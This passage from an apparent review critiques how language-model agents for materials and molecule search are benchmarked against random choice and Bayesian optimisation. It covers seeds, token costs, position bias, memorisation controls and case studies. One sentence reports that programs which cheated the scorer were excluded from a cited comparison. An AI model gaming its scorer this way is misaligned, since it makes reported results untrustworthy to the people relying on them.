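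Qin and colleagues found that random single edits to a starting molecule beat an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, on predicted binding to a protein when both were limited to 30 queries. They also wrote a baseline that submits known reference molecules and small variations on them, to measure how much of a score comes from information in the task itself. For crystals, the equivalent baselines would be random element swaps in known structures and a list of the closest known materials.

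A guided search can also do worse than chance. Rohr and colleagues found settings with factors below 0.05, which means the search was more than 20 times worse than random choice. In one poor setting, the search always measured the catalyst with the most uncertain prediction, which improves the model overall but does not favour good catalysts. Reporting results for random choice alongside those for Bayesian optimisation would reveal such a failure.

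### Repeated runs and luck

Chance affects every search through the starting points, the sampling of a language model's answers and the order of the candidate list. Evaluators therefore repeat each search with different random seeds (the numbers that fix those choices) and report the average result with its uncertainty. If the results of n runs have a standard deviation s, the standard error of their average is s/√n.

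In Demir and colleagues' coercivity test, the 25 Bayesian optimisation runs had a mean of 92 queries and a standard deviation of 63. The standard error is 12.6, so the true mean is probably within about 25 queries of 92. With five runs, the margin would be at least 55 queries either way, too wide to distinguish the method from a rival that needed 130. Cinquin and colleagues used five seeds for each setting, Malik and colleagues ran five searches for each chemical system, and Rohr and colleagues used 50 starting points. Cinquin's and Malik's groups averaged over many tasks, which partly makes up for the small number of runs but doesn't make the result for any single task more reliable.

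Starting every method from the same candidates also helps, because a lucky start then benefits them all and largely cancels out of the comparison. Demir and colleagues did this with 25 candidates. Random choice from a known list doesn't need this step, because its average can be calculated from the formula.

Unlike the average, the best of ten runs with 50 queries each is in effect the result of a search with 500 queries. In the list of 1,000 candidates with ten hits, random choice finds at least one hit in 40% of runs with 50 queries, but in 99.9% of runs with 500. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) studied how to split a budget between more runs and longer ones, using language models that write and improve programs. The ranking of the search strategies changed with the split and the total budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the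 best with 40.

### Equal budgets and the costs that queries leave out

The efficiency measures above count only oracle queries, so two methods with the same count can still use very different amounts of other resources. Malik and colleagues partly allowed for this by roughly matching the number of generated structures. Their step-by-step pipelines generate 32 candidates before each of 50 queries, 1,600 in all, while the ranking pipeline generates 1,024. An agent's surrogate calls between queries are harder to match, but an evaluation can report the number of calls for every method or give each method the same allowance.

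Language models also use tokens, the pieces of text they read and write, and an agent uses more of them for later proposals because its prompt grows with its history. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes over 600 logged runs in which GPT-5 mini improved programs by evolutionary search. One evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, about six times as many as an independent attempt written from the task description alone. When both methods had the same number of tokens and programs that cheated the scorer were excluded, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons, and by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on one geometry problem. The evolutionary runs were still improving where the comparison stopped, so these margins may underestimate evolution's advantage.

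*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four areas of programming and mathematics. In every area, at least one of two simple methods matched or beat the elaborate pipeline on an equal budget. One method took independent samples from the model, and the other showed the model some of its earlier successes. Neither study involved materials, where a query can cost much more than a program run. The independent-sample test is still easy to copy. The evaluator asks the same language model for 50 candidates without showing it any results, then compares them with the closed loop's candidates to see how much the feedback helped.

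Token totals don't translate directly into money. *Agentic High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Hypothesis- and Evidence-Guided Search* (2026) gives the bill for a search as

C = p_hit T_hit + p_miss T_miss + p_out T_out,

where each T is a number of tokens and each p is a price. The three terms cover input that the provider has stored from an earlier call, new input and output. In that study's 320 searches, the method with the most tokens also reused 94% of its input, compared with 16% to 36% for its rivals, so the token ranking and the price ranking may differ. Classical Bayesian optimisation has no token cost, but fitting the model and searching for the next candidate take computing time. The spread among language models is large too: in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026), a benchmark of optimisation agents, models with similar scores differed greatly in token cost.

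Whether the extra cost matters depends on the oracle. Let each query cost c_oracle, and let the agent spend c_agent on deciding what to query. Against a baseline whose decisions cost almost nothing, the agent reaches its target more cheaply if

c_agent < (AF − 1) c_oracle.

In the worked example, AF(3) is 3, so the agent is worth using if a decision costs less than two queries. *Janus* (2026) reports that, in five engineering problems, a language model that searched directly used 32,000 to 266,000 tokens per oracle query, 5.9 to 11.1 times as many as the framework the paper proposes. Those tokens cost little compared with days of laboratory work. But when the oracle is an MLIP that relaxes a crystal in seconds, the same agent could easily cost more than the queries it saves, and random choice with a larger budget might reach the target first.

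## Tests in search spaces where every answer is already known

When the oracle is a table that covers the whole search space, evaluators can repeat a search hundreds of times, check whether it found the true optimum, and count the good candidates it missed. Such a test is called retrospective because it replays a search through existing results. The finite list of scored candidates is called the pool.

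A pool holds only the materials that somebody chose to measure, so a replay can't show how a method would do with a proposal outside it. *Out-of-the-Box Tabular Foundation Models for Bayesian Optimization in Materials Discovery* (2026) points out that four pools in one standard set of five were collected along the path of a Bayesian optimisation campaign, which may favour methods that search in a similar way. Pools are also far easier to search than the spaces they come from. Random choice finds the best of 81 ceramics after about 41 draws, but would need about 300,000 to find the best of the 605,000 compositions that the original study considered.

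### Choosing from a numbered list

Demir and colleagues compared language models with Bayesian optimisation on four tasks of this kind in August 2026. They used five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Gemma 4 31B from Google, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and three sizes of Qwen3.5 from Alibaba. Two of the tasks used the same 921 thin films of iron, cobalt and nickel, with Kerr rotation as the target in one and coercivity in the other. The third used 312 steels, with yield strength as the target. The fourth used the 81 ceramics, with electrostrain as the target, which is how much a material stretches in an electric field.

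In the main version of the test, the model saw every untested candidate in one randomly ordered list. Each search started from one known material and ran until it found the best candidate in the pool. The table gives the average number of queries over 25 starting points. The Bayesian optimisation used a Gaussian process and expected improvement.

| Method | Kerr rotation (921) | Coercivity (921) | Steel strength (312) | Electrostrain (81) |
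|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 462 | 448 | 159 | 40 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 8 | 92 | 43 | 18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 210 | 44 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 195 | 48 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 46 | 290 | 50 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 23 | 258 | 53 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 111 | 236 | 88 | 14 |

Full runs of the largest Qwen model took too much computation on the three bigger pools, so its results there come from a version that showed it 300 candidates at a time.

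All five language models beat random choice on every task, by a factor of 1.4 to 20. Bayesian optimisation was clearly better than all of them on the two magnetic tasks. For coercivity, it needed 92 queries and the best language model needed 195, a gap of about four standard errors. For steel strength, Gemma needed 44 queries and Bayesian optimisation needed 43, which is not a distinguishable difference.

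Electrostrain is the only task where some language models beat Bayesian optimisation, and the margin is small. DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed 4.6 fewer queries, with a standard error of about 3.5 if we treat the runs as independent. The baseline's result also depended heavily on its inputs. Its Gaussian process needed 37 queries, hardly better than random choice, when it received all 15 features that the language models saw, but only 18 when it received just the eight that describe the composition. The team chose the eight-feature version for the main comparison after seeing both results, which favours the baseline. If the team had tried only the 15-feature version, it could have reported a large win for language models.

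Larger models did not reliably perform better. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen beat the 35-billion one on every task, and the 397-billion one had no consistent advantage over either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came first on electrostrain but last on Kerr rotation and steel strength, so a model's rank in one pool does little to predict its rank in another.

All these figures count the queries needed to find the single best entry, so a search that found the second-best material at once and then stalled would score badly. Other measures can change the ranking of the methods, as happened when *Out-of-the-Box Tabular Foundation Models* rescored its searches by the share of the pool's top 5% that they found instead of the best value reached.

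### Batches and position bias

Demir and colleagues also ran the test as a tournament. The program splits the untested candidates into random batches of 20, and the model picks a winner from each. The winners go into new batches until one candidate remains, and the program looks up its score. With 920 untested films, a single query takes 50 calls to the language model: 46 for the first round, three for the second and one for the final.

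| Model (batches of 20) | Kerr rotation | Coercivity | Steel strength | Electrostrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 13 | 390 | 78 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 | 469 | 65 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 22 | 380 | 53 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 14 | 179 | 82 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17 | 242 | 33 | 12 |

The tournament helped all five models on Kerr rotation and four of them on electrostrain. It hurt four on steel strength, and on coercivity it made Qwen3.5-27B no better than random choice. The largest Qwen model's coercivity figure comes from batches of 32. When the team varied the batch size, searches for steel strength and coercivity generally went faster with large batches, and searches on the other two tasks with small ones. Nobody running a new search would know in advance which kind of task it was. Bayesian optimisation stayed ahead of the language models on both magnetic tasks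 in either format.

One reason to use batches is position bias, the tendency of a language model to prefer certain places in a list whatever stands there. The team measured it by dividing the list into 150 equal stretches and comparing the share of picks q_b in each stretch with an even spread:

D = Σ q_b ln(150 q_b).

D is zero when a model spreads its picks evenly over the whole list. A model that picked evenly from only a fraction f of the list would score ln(1/f). On the steels, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 1.47, the same as picking evenly from 23% of the list. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 0.75, which corresponds to 47%.

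In the tournament, the position-bias values on the steels are higher, between 2.04 and 2.13, but the team warns against comparing them directly with the others. A batch of 20 can fill only 20 of the 150 stretches, so even an unbiased model would score ln(150/20) = 2.01. Subtracting this leaves 0.03 to 0.12, so position bias nearly disappears in small batches. That fits the result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most biased model on this task, whose average on the steels fell from 88 queries to 33.

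Position bias alone can't explain the 88, though. The program reshuffled the list for every query, so a model that read only the first 100 of the 312 steels would still see the best one about every third round. If it always recognised that steel, it would need about three queries. Weak judgement therefore also slowed the searches. With a fixed order, the bias would do much more damage, because the model would never see some candidates.

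### What the names of the elements add

To test whether the models used any knowledge of chemistry, Demir and colleagues replaced the element names in the steel task with labels such as x1 and x2, and described the goal only as maximising an unknown score. Nine of the ten combinations of model and format still beat random choice. The models can therefore find patterns in numbers alone, as a surrogate model does. Restoring the names improved the average in eight of the ten combinations, including all five whole-list tests. In the two exceptions, both in the tournament, the error bars overlapped.

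The names could help because the model has general knowledge, such as which elements strengthen steel, or because it has read this particular table, which is public and widely used. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The next section describes a control that partly addresses this by randomly reassigning the scores among the candidates.

### Writing a proposal and matching it to the list

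A model can also propose an experiment in writing, and a second program can find the closest entry in the pool. *Training-Free Active Learning Framework in Materials Science with Large Language Models* (Wang, Espinosa Castañeda and colleagues, November 2025) tested this approach with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones. The second program was a commercial reranker, a model that scores how well two texts match. The four pools held between 73 and 323 candidates each and covered the same 312 steels, conductive films of a polymer with carbon nanotubes, perovskites (a family of solar-cell materials) under heat and light, and porous polymer membranes.

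Claude received the data either as a compact list of parameters or as a short experimental report in prose. It found the best candidate after testing less than 30% of the pool on average, except on the steels with the prose format, where it needed 44%. The paper's headline claim is a saving of more than 70%. The review *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) specifies that this is relative to testing the whole pool. Random choice needs half the pool on average, so a search that needs 30% is about 1.7 times as fast.

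The comparison with machine learning also needs care. The team ran four baseline models (a random forest, boosted decision trees, a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network), each with a range of settings for how strongly the search favours uncertain candidates. On the steels, the baselines needed 38% to 81% of the pool in their worst cases, against 18% for Claude with the compact format. But the baselines' worst cases include their worst settings. If the prompt format counts as a setting, Claude's worst case was 55%, in the middle of the baselines' range. A separate comparison is better evidence for Claude, because it gave each baseline its best setting, chosen after the fact, and the baselines still generally needed as much data as Claude or more.

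Demir and colleagues tried the same idea on the steels and got a different result. Gemma 4 31B needed 49 queries with proposal and matching, close to the 44 it needed when choosing from the list. Qwen3.5-27B needed 124 with proposal and matching but only 48 when choosing from the list. Their version used the language model itself as the matcher and tested different models, so the result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it does show that the method's success depends on its components.

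The membrane pool tested for memorisation, because its data were unpublished and can't have been in Claude's training data. Claude did best on this pool with the prose format, converging well ahead of all four baselines. Recall of the table can't explain that result, but general knowledge of how such membranes form could, and a useful assistant should have that knowledge. Part of the prose format's advantage may come from the matching step, since compact proposals for this pool matched their entries noticeably less well. The team cites a 2026 journal article for the membranes, so the test may not work for newer models, whose training data could include it.

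Even with the randomness setting at zero, Claude's results varied about as much when a search was repeated from the same starting point as when the starting point changed. Running one search from each of several starting points would therefore not separate the two sources of variation. Claude also jumped between distant candidates throughout the run, and in the membrane search it travelled as far through the pool as a random walk did. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that it draws on contextual knowledge instead of following a trend in the data.

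The numerical methods have improved as well. TabPFN is a neural network trained once, on a huge number of artificial tables. It predicts new values from the results in its input without retraining, much as a language model uses the record in its prompt, but it also gives an explicit probability for each prediction. *Out-of-the-Box Tabular Foundation Models* compared it with Gaussian processes and other models on 15 pools of 66 to 1,386 candidates. The pools come from two benchmarks, and a version of TabPFN came first on both. The study comes partly from Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, and the best version of each method was chosen after the results were known.

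The team also tested seven Gaussian-process kernels, and the best one changed from pool to pool. On two of the five pools in one benchmark, the spread between kernels was about as large as the gap between the Gaussian processes and random choice. Wang's and Demir's groups each used one type of kernel and neither included TabPFN, so the numerical methods in their comparisons could have been stronger.

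### Two million elpasolites

The largest test of this kind uses a family of crystals named after the mineral elpasolite, AlNaK2F6. The general formula is ABC2D6, where each letter marks a type of site in the crystal and a different element occupies each. Faber, Lindmaa and colleagues (2015), in *Machine Learning Energies of 2 M Elpasolite (ABC2D6) Crystals*, filled the sites with 39 main-group elements in every possible way, which gives

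39 × 38 × 37 × 36 = 1,974,024 compositions.

*Machine Learning Energies of 2 Million Elpasolite (ABC2D6) Crystals* (2016) ran DFT on 10,000 of these crystals and trained a model on the results to predict the formation energies of the rest. *Assessing Deep Generative Models in Chemical Composition Space* (2022) used the resulting table to test whether three types of trained generator could find the 3,740 compositions with formation energies below −2.26 eV per atom, about 0.19% of the table.

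In *General-purpose LLMs as Constrained Crystal Composition Generators*, Oschinski, Ach and colleagues (May 2026) gave the same task to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken. GPT-5.4 proposed one composition at a time. After each proposal, the program looked up the composition's energy and added it to the history, which the model received in full before proposing again. Across three runs of 5,000 proposals each, it found an average of 3,577 of the 3,740 targets.

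The study doesn't report random choice, but 5,000 random draws from all the compositions would be expected to find 5,000 × 3,740 / 1,974,024, or about 9 targets. A second baseline fixes fluorine on the D site, where it sits in 99.7% of the targets. This leaves 38 × 37 × 36 = 50,616 compositions, of which about 3,730 are targets, so 5,000 random draws would be expected to find about 370.

| Method | Targets found in 5,000 proposals | Share of all targets |
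|---|---|---|
| Random choice (calculated) | About 9 | 0.3% |
| Random choice with fluorine on the D site (calculated) | About 370 | 10% |
| Variational autoencoder | 1,511 | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,569 | 42% |
| Generative adversarial network | 1,726 | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 with feedback | 3,577 | 96% |

GPT-5.4 found almost 400 times as many targets as random choice, but only about ten times as many as random choice with the fluorine rule. The rule works because of simple chemistry. Compounds of elements that attract electrons tend to have favourable formation energies, and fluorine attracts electrons most strongly. The tenfold gain better measures what the model added beyond this rule, and it is still large.

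The comparison between the trained generators and GPT-5.4 is uneven because the generators learned from data before the test and saw no results during it, whereas GPT-5.4 learned from every proposal. The generators also had no memory of their earlier proposals. They first repeated themselves after 35 to 91 proposals, while GPT-5.4 did so after 159 to 548. In a real search, a program could discard repeats before they reached the oracle, so counting 5,000 proposals penalises the generators more than counting 5,000 oracle queries would. Oschinski and colleagues acknowledge the difference in feedback and argue that the ease of adding feedback is a strength of language models.

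A fairer comparison would include a surrogate model that also learns from each result. Such a model might do very well here, because the energies in the table come from a fairly simple regression. That regression describes each crystal by the row and column of its four elements in the periodic table, and similar crystals get similar energies. A Gaussian-process surrogate makes nearly the same assumption. The test didn't include this comparison, so it shows that GPT-5.4 beats generators that can't learn during the search, but not whether it beats Bayesian optimisation.

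### What made GPT-5.4 succeed

Oschinski and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None (medium reasoning, feedback after each proposal) | 96% of targets found |
| Low or minimal reasoning | 88%; minimal reasoning costs 65% as much as medium |
| Reasoning switched off | Marked drop |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Repeats outnumber new finds after about 3,300 to 4,500 proposals |
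| GPT-5.4-nano | Repeats outnumber new finds after about 3,000 to 4,100 proposals |
| Feedback after every 10 to 50 proposals | Somewhat worse, with far fewer calls |
| Feedback after every 100 or 250 proposals | Worse again |
| All 5,000 proposals in one answer, no feedback | Substantial drop |

Reasoning took up only 7% of the tokens at the medium setting, yet switching it off made performance much worse. The models in the steel and thin-film tests, which all ran without reasoning, may therefore have performed below their best. The smaller models' main failure was losing track of what they had already proposed. This hardly matters for a user who wants only about 25 candidates, and the smaller models may be good enough.

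The loss without feedback is the team's main evidence that GPT-5.4 didn't simply recall the table, since a model that had memorised the targets could have listed them in one go. Without feedback, GPT-5.4 mostly replaced the elements of the original mineral with their neighbours in the periodic table. With feedback, it settled quickly on fluorine for the D site and tried a much wider range of elements on the other three sites.

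The argument is persuasive about memorisation of the list itself. However, besides hiding the energies, the control asked for 5,000 compositions in a single long answer, where language models may drift or repeat themselves. A cleaner control would keep the separate calls and the list of earlier proposals, and hide only the energies.

The team also removed the word "elpasolite" from the prompt and tried three starting examples: the real mineral, the bare formula ABC2D6, and ArKrN2C6, which has the highest energy in the table. Starting with the real mineral led to better early proposals, but GPT-5.4 put fluorine on the D site in all three cases. When the researchers completely disguised the formulas, the model still worked out from the energies which sites mattered and found good candidates. As with the disguised steels, some of the model's skill is finding patterns, which doesn't require knowing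 chemistry.

Long searches take a lot of computation because the prompt keeps growing. The number of earlier entries the model reads grows with the square of the number of proposals, reaching about 12.5 million over 5,000 proposals. With feedback after every 50 proposals, the model reads about 250,000. This explains the interest in batches of 10 to 50, which kept much of the performance.

### Errors in the elpasolite table

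The targets are predictions, and some are doubtful. Swapping the elements on sites A and B should make almost no difference to the energy, but in 688 pairs only one version is below the threshold. Another 262 targets contain noble gases, which rarely form compounds. Oschinski and colleagues suggest that these errors explain some of GPT-5.4's misses and that its true performance may be better than 96%.

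The errors also raise the score. GPT-5.4 missed only 163 targets on average, so it found at least 525 of the 688 whose mirror versions fell on the other side of the threshold. It also began proposing noble-gas compounds after about 3,100 proposals, when it had presumably used up many of the more sensible options. It learned the table's quirks from the feedback along with the chemistry, as it would with any imperfect oracle.

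A low formation energy also does not guarantee that a material is stable. Faber and colleagues took the 274,213 elpasolites with negative predicted formation energies and no noble gases, and compared each with known competing materials. Their model placed 2,133 below the hull, but DFT confirmed only 128 of those. They explain that selecting the lowest predictions favours crystals whose energies the model has underestimated. The elpasolite test therefore measures how well a search covers a defined region of a table, not how many stable materials it finds.

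### An agent that kept finding the same frameworks

*Escaping the Hydrolysis Trap* (Peivaste, Boscher and colleagues, March 2026) reported a test on covalent organic frameworks, which are porous crystals made of organic molecules joined by strong bonds. Some of these could use sunlight to make hydrogen from water, but many fall apart in water. The pool had 820 combinations of seven corner molecules, 19 linking molecules, four types of bond between them and ten small side groups.

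A candidate was a hit if it absorbed the right light, had electrons energetic enough to produce hydrogen, and scored at least 0.7 on a formula for stability in water. The team calculated the electronic properties with an approximate quantum method, which they eventually ran on the entire pool. The calculations succeeded for 670 candidates, and 38 of those were hits.

The agent, Ara, ran on Google's Gemini-3-flash-preview. The team compared it with random choice and Bayesian optimisation over 200 queries, with five runs of each.

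| Method | First hit, on average | Queries that returned a hit (of 200) | Repeats allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Query 25 | 9 | Yes |
| Bayesian optimisation | Query 22 | 28 | No |
| Ara | Query 12 | 105 | Yes |

Ara's early lead could be due to chance. Random search should need about 21 draws on average to find its first hit, with a standard deviation nearly as large, so the average of five random runs is typically off by about nine. Ara's 12 is only about that far below 21. The Bayesian optimisation also made its first 20 queries at random, and 20 random draws have about a 62% chance of including a hit, so in most runs its first hit probably came before it had chosen any queries itself.

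The hit counts are not comparable either, because Ara could test the same candidate more than once and Bayesian optimisation could not. The search space contained only 38 hits, so Bayesian optimisation could return a hit on at most 19% of its 200 queries. At least 67 of Ara's 105 hits were repeats. Bayesian optimisation found 28 distinct hits, 74% of the total, and Peivaste and colleagues report that Ara found far fewer.

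They rank random choice between the two in diversity. Random draws should find about eight distinct hits in 200 queries. If the ranking holds for distinct hits, Ara found fewer than eight and spent most of the run returning to them.

Ara probably repeated itself partly because its prompt included only the last ten results and the five best so far, along with a request to choose a new combination if possible. GPT-5.4 received every earlier proposal in the elpasolite test and repeated itself much less. The program could not read 23% of Ara's answers and replaced them with random picks.

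Ara shifted towards one type of bond, vinylene, which water can't break, and then adjusted the side groups to tune light absorption. In a logged run of 20 queries, it found its first hit on the fourth. Bayesian optimisation instead kept testing unfamiliar regions because its formula rewards uncertainty. The team considers Ara better for a tight budget and Bayesian optimisation better for mapping the whole space. The recommendation of Ara holds only if repeated hits are useful, which they rarely are in a laboratory.

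Testing the candidates with vinylene bonds first, in random order, is a simple equivalent of Ara's insight. Only 40 of the 820 candidates have these bonds, and 30 of those are hits, so a chemist following this rule would find a hit after one or two queries and have 30 of the 38 hits after 40. The stability formula gives vinylene the highest score by design, and the prompt told the agent about the trade-off between stability and activity. The rule is the counterpart of fixing fluorine in the elpasolite test, and it does better than any of the three methods in the study.

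The Bayesian optimisation may also have started with a poor length scale. It described each candidate by 2,048 standardised features and began with a length scale of 1, whereas the rule that worked well for Cinquin and colleagues would have started at about 45. The software could adjust the value up to 100, so the effect is uncertain.

### Combining language models with Bayesian optimisation

Ara is good at picking a chemical family and Bayesian optimisation is good at covering it, which suggests using both, but the way of combining them matters. Demir and colleagues had Bayesian optimisation draw up a shortlist of its 2 to 16 best candidates and let the language model choose among them. The model did about as well as choosing from the shortlist at random, so on those tasks its knowledge added nothing once the Gaussian process had ranked the candidates.

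In *Agentic-MatriBO* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the language model chooses the surrogate model, acquisition function and search strategy, and can change them during the run. A fixed program checks that these parts fit together and selects the candidate. The team tested the system in October 2026 on four pools, with five runs each, and compared it with eight other methods.

The system had the best average final result on all four pools. On a pool of covalent organic frameworks, it reached the true optimum in every run, even when all the methods began from the same starting candidates, so a well-informed start does not fully explain its success there. When the score also counted how quickly the search improved, the system was far ahead on the frameworks, about level with the best rival on two pools, and behind on a set of chemical reactions called Suzuki–Miyaura couplings. With five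 runs per pool and no significance tests, the three smaller differences could easily be luck.

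## Experiments that separate reasoning from recall and luck

When a language model finds a good material quickly, it may have learned from the results of its earlier proposals or recalled published data about the candidates in the test. It may also have used general chemical knowledge that would help with any similar problem, such as which metals bind a gas weakly, or it may have been lucky, which is easy in a small search space. The difference matters to anyone planning a search, because recall is useless for materials that nobody has measured. Evaluators can't distinguish these explanations from the score alone, so they change one part of the test and check whether the score changes.

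| Explanation | Control | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from results | Shuffle the results or hide them | The score drops |
| Recall of published data | Disguise the candidates and their values, or use data the model can't have seen | The score drops |
| General knowledge | Remove the names, then the chemical descriptions too | The score drops only when the descriptions go |
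| Luck | Calculate what random choice achieves, and repeat the search many times with several targets | The advantage disappears |

### Giving the model false results

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether an agent that chooses which genes to switch off in human cells learns from its results. In each of five rounds, the model named 128 genes, and the program looked up their effects in a table of more than 18,000 genes and added the results to the next prompt. In a second version, the program shuffled the results among the genes. If genes A, B and C had scored 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, the prompt might give A 0.1, B 0.2 and C 0.9. The shuffled results no longer show which genes matter, so a model that learns from results should do worse.

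The table adds up the average number of hits over five gene data sets.

| Model | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | 139 | 150 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 183 | 195 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 265 | 270 |
| Random choice | 152 | – |

None of the models did worse with shuffled results. The small gains from shuffling are probably noise, since each figure comes from five runs per data set. Qwen's result is not very informative, because it found fewer hits than random choice even with true results and so had no advantage to lose. Claude's result is the most informative. Claude found about 75% more hits than random choice with both true and shuffled results, so its advantage must have come from what it already knew about genes.

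A separate experiment supports this explanation. Gupta and colleagues built a hybrid in which the language model suggests a few promising genes and a program tests their closest relatives. The hybrid found 454 hits across the five data sets when Claude 4 Sonnet suggested the genes and 240 when the genes were random.

The paper also reports that classical methods consistently beat the agents. This is true of linear UCB, which fits a straight-line relation between a gene's features and its score, then favours genes whose predicted score is high or uncertain. Its best version found 421 hits. The other classical method, a Gaussian process, was a weak baseline that found fewer hits than random choice on four of the five gene data sets.

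The study is good evidence about its own setting, but that setting differs from most materials searches. The paper reports the shuffling test only for genes, although it also covers three sets of molecules. The three models in that test date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model. They received results in batches of 128 and had only four chances to use them. By contrast, GPT-5.4 received feedback after every proposal in the elpasolite test, and it did much worse when that feedback was withheld.

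### How newer models use results

Later studies found that language models do react to results. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, had a model choose settings for adapting neural networks that solve physics equations. When they swapped the scores among the settings already tried, the model's next proposal changed in every case. Rewriting the record without changing its values had no comparable effect, so the model was responding to the scores and not the wording. Unlike Gupta's test, this one measures whether the next choice depends on the results, which doesn't show that the choice is better.

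Overreaction may be one reason a model can use feedback yet gain little from it. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, on seven data sets covering proteins, chemical reactions and metal catalysts. A rational searcher can't predict whether its estimate will next rise or fall, because it would already have adjusted the estimate. The models broke this rule, as their high estimates tended to fall and their low ones to rise, which happens when earlier results have moved the estimates too far. No setup clearly beat the average statistical method across the data sets.

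Two other studies found little or no benefit from repeated feedback:

- *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) used 36 sets of laboratory measurements. A language model that could revise its search strategy after each batch of results did no better than one that chose a strategy once. The difference in ranking accuracy was −0.011, with a 95% interval from −0.028 to +0.007. The paper notes that this doesn't prove the two are equivalent.
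- Chen, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *FGSS-BO*, shuffled the feedback in the notes that GPT-4o mini kept on its hypotheses. Shuffling raised one measure of search performance and lowered another, and both intervals included zero. This is a weak test, because the part of the system that predicted scores still had the true results, and there were only six runs of each version.

Performance also depends on the type of candidate. *When Do LLMs Improve Bayesian Optimization?* found that reasoning models did badly on molecules written as text codes, partly because they handled the codes poorly, but did very well at designing short protein segments. Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) still describe the evidence on feedback for genes as conflicting in *Biology-in-the-loop*. In their system, a language model chooses genes for the first three of ten rounds, and then a network trained on 1,349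 earlier experiments takes over.

Newer models therefore respond to feedback, but there is less evidence that this improves their search. None of the shuffled-feedback tests above used crystals, so they are only indirect evidence about materials.

### Twenty-eight metals and two kinds of random choice

*Hierarchical Multi-agent Large Language Model Reasoning for Autonomous Functional Materials Discovery* (Rothfarb, Davis and colleagues, December 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on a search with only 28 candidates, few enough that an agent could succeed by luck. The system, MASTER, looks for a metal atom, from scandium to gold, that binds carbon monoxide with a chosen strength when the metal atom sits on a copper surface. The agent names a metal, receives its DFT-calculated binding energy, and continues until an energy falls inside the target window. The team ran 100 searches for each window at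 each of four levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering.

Several of the 28 metals fall inside each window, so random choice needs far fewer calculations than the 14.5 it would average if only one metal were right. The table applies the formula for random choice to the published energies. An ideal agent picks a correct metal first every time.

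| Target energy (eV) | Metals that qualify | Average draws for random choice | Saving by an ideal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 to −1.6 | Ru, Re, Os, Ir | 5.8 | 83% |
| −1.2 to −0.9 | Fe, Nb, Ta, Pt | 5.8 | 83% |
| −0.6 to −0.3 | Ti, Cr, Mn, Cu, Hf | 4.8 | 79% |
| −0.3 to 0 | Sc, Y, Au | 7.25 | 86% |

The paper claims that MASTER needs up to 90% fewer simulations than trial and error. This can't be an average saving, since even an ideal agent would save at most 86% on average. The same limit applies to the team's second set of targets, in which nitrogen atoms hold the metal in a sheet of carbon. The 90% figure probably comes from comparing how many calculations each method needs before all its runs have succeeded. Random choice can take up to 26 draws to find one of three metals, so this measure depends on the unluckiest searches.

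The average gain is smaller. In the −0.3 to 0 window, a single GPT-5 agent needed an average of 3.5 calculations at minimal reasoning effort and 2.6 at high effort, which is 2.1 and 2.8 times faster than random choice. Measured against 14.5 draws, the high-effort result would look 5.6 times faster, twice the true gain.

In the −2.0 to −1.6 window, 38% of random searches succeed within three draws, so a few quick successes would prove little and the searches had to be repeated.

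The study had two controls for randomness. One agent had to call a random-number generator and accept its choice. The other, which the team called the rogue agent, was a language model told to choose at random and ignore chemistry. Its choices were not random. The early ones were mostly heavy metals, and in the −0.3 to 0 window it often chose iridium, osmium, rhenium, rhodium and tungsten. None of those five qualifies there, and the rogue agent did worse than the random-number agent. But three of them are correct for the −2.0 to −1.6 window, where the rogue agent outperformed every other agent in the study, including those told to use chemistry.

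Testing several targets that need different answers is a useful control. If Rothfarb and colleagues had tested only the strong-binding window, a fixed preference for heavy metals would have looked like skill. The rogue agent also shows that asking a language model to choose randomly is a poor substitute for using a random-number generator.

With more reasoning effort, the agent generally needed about one fewer calculation, and some of that gain came before it had seen any results. In the −0.3 to 0 eV window, the minimal-effort agent nearly always tried silver first, whose energy of +0.03 eV is just outside the window. The high-effort agent first tried gold, one of the three correct metals, in about a third of runs, whereas a random first pick would be correct 11% of the time. Reasoning therefore helped the model use what it already knew about chemistry. The study didn't shuffle the binding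 energies, a control that would show how much the model also learned from them.

Two agents that proposed metals independently, with a third to decide between them, did no better than one agent. But when one agent drew up a shortlist and another ranked it, each search needed up to 2.14 fewer calculations than with a single agent.

### Ten ingredients and a simulated game

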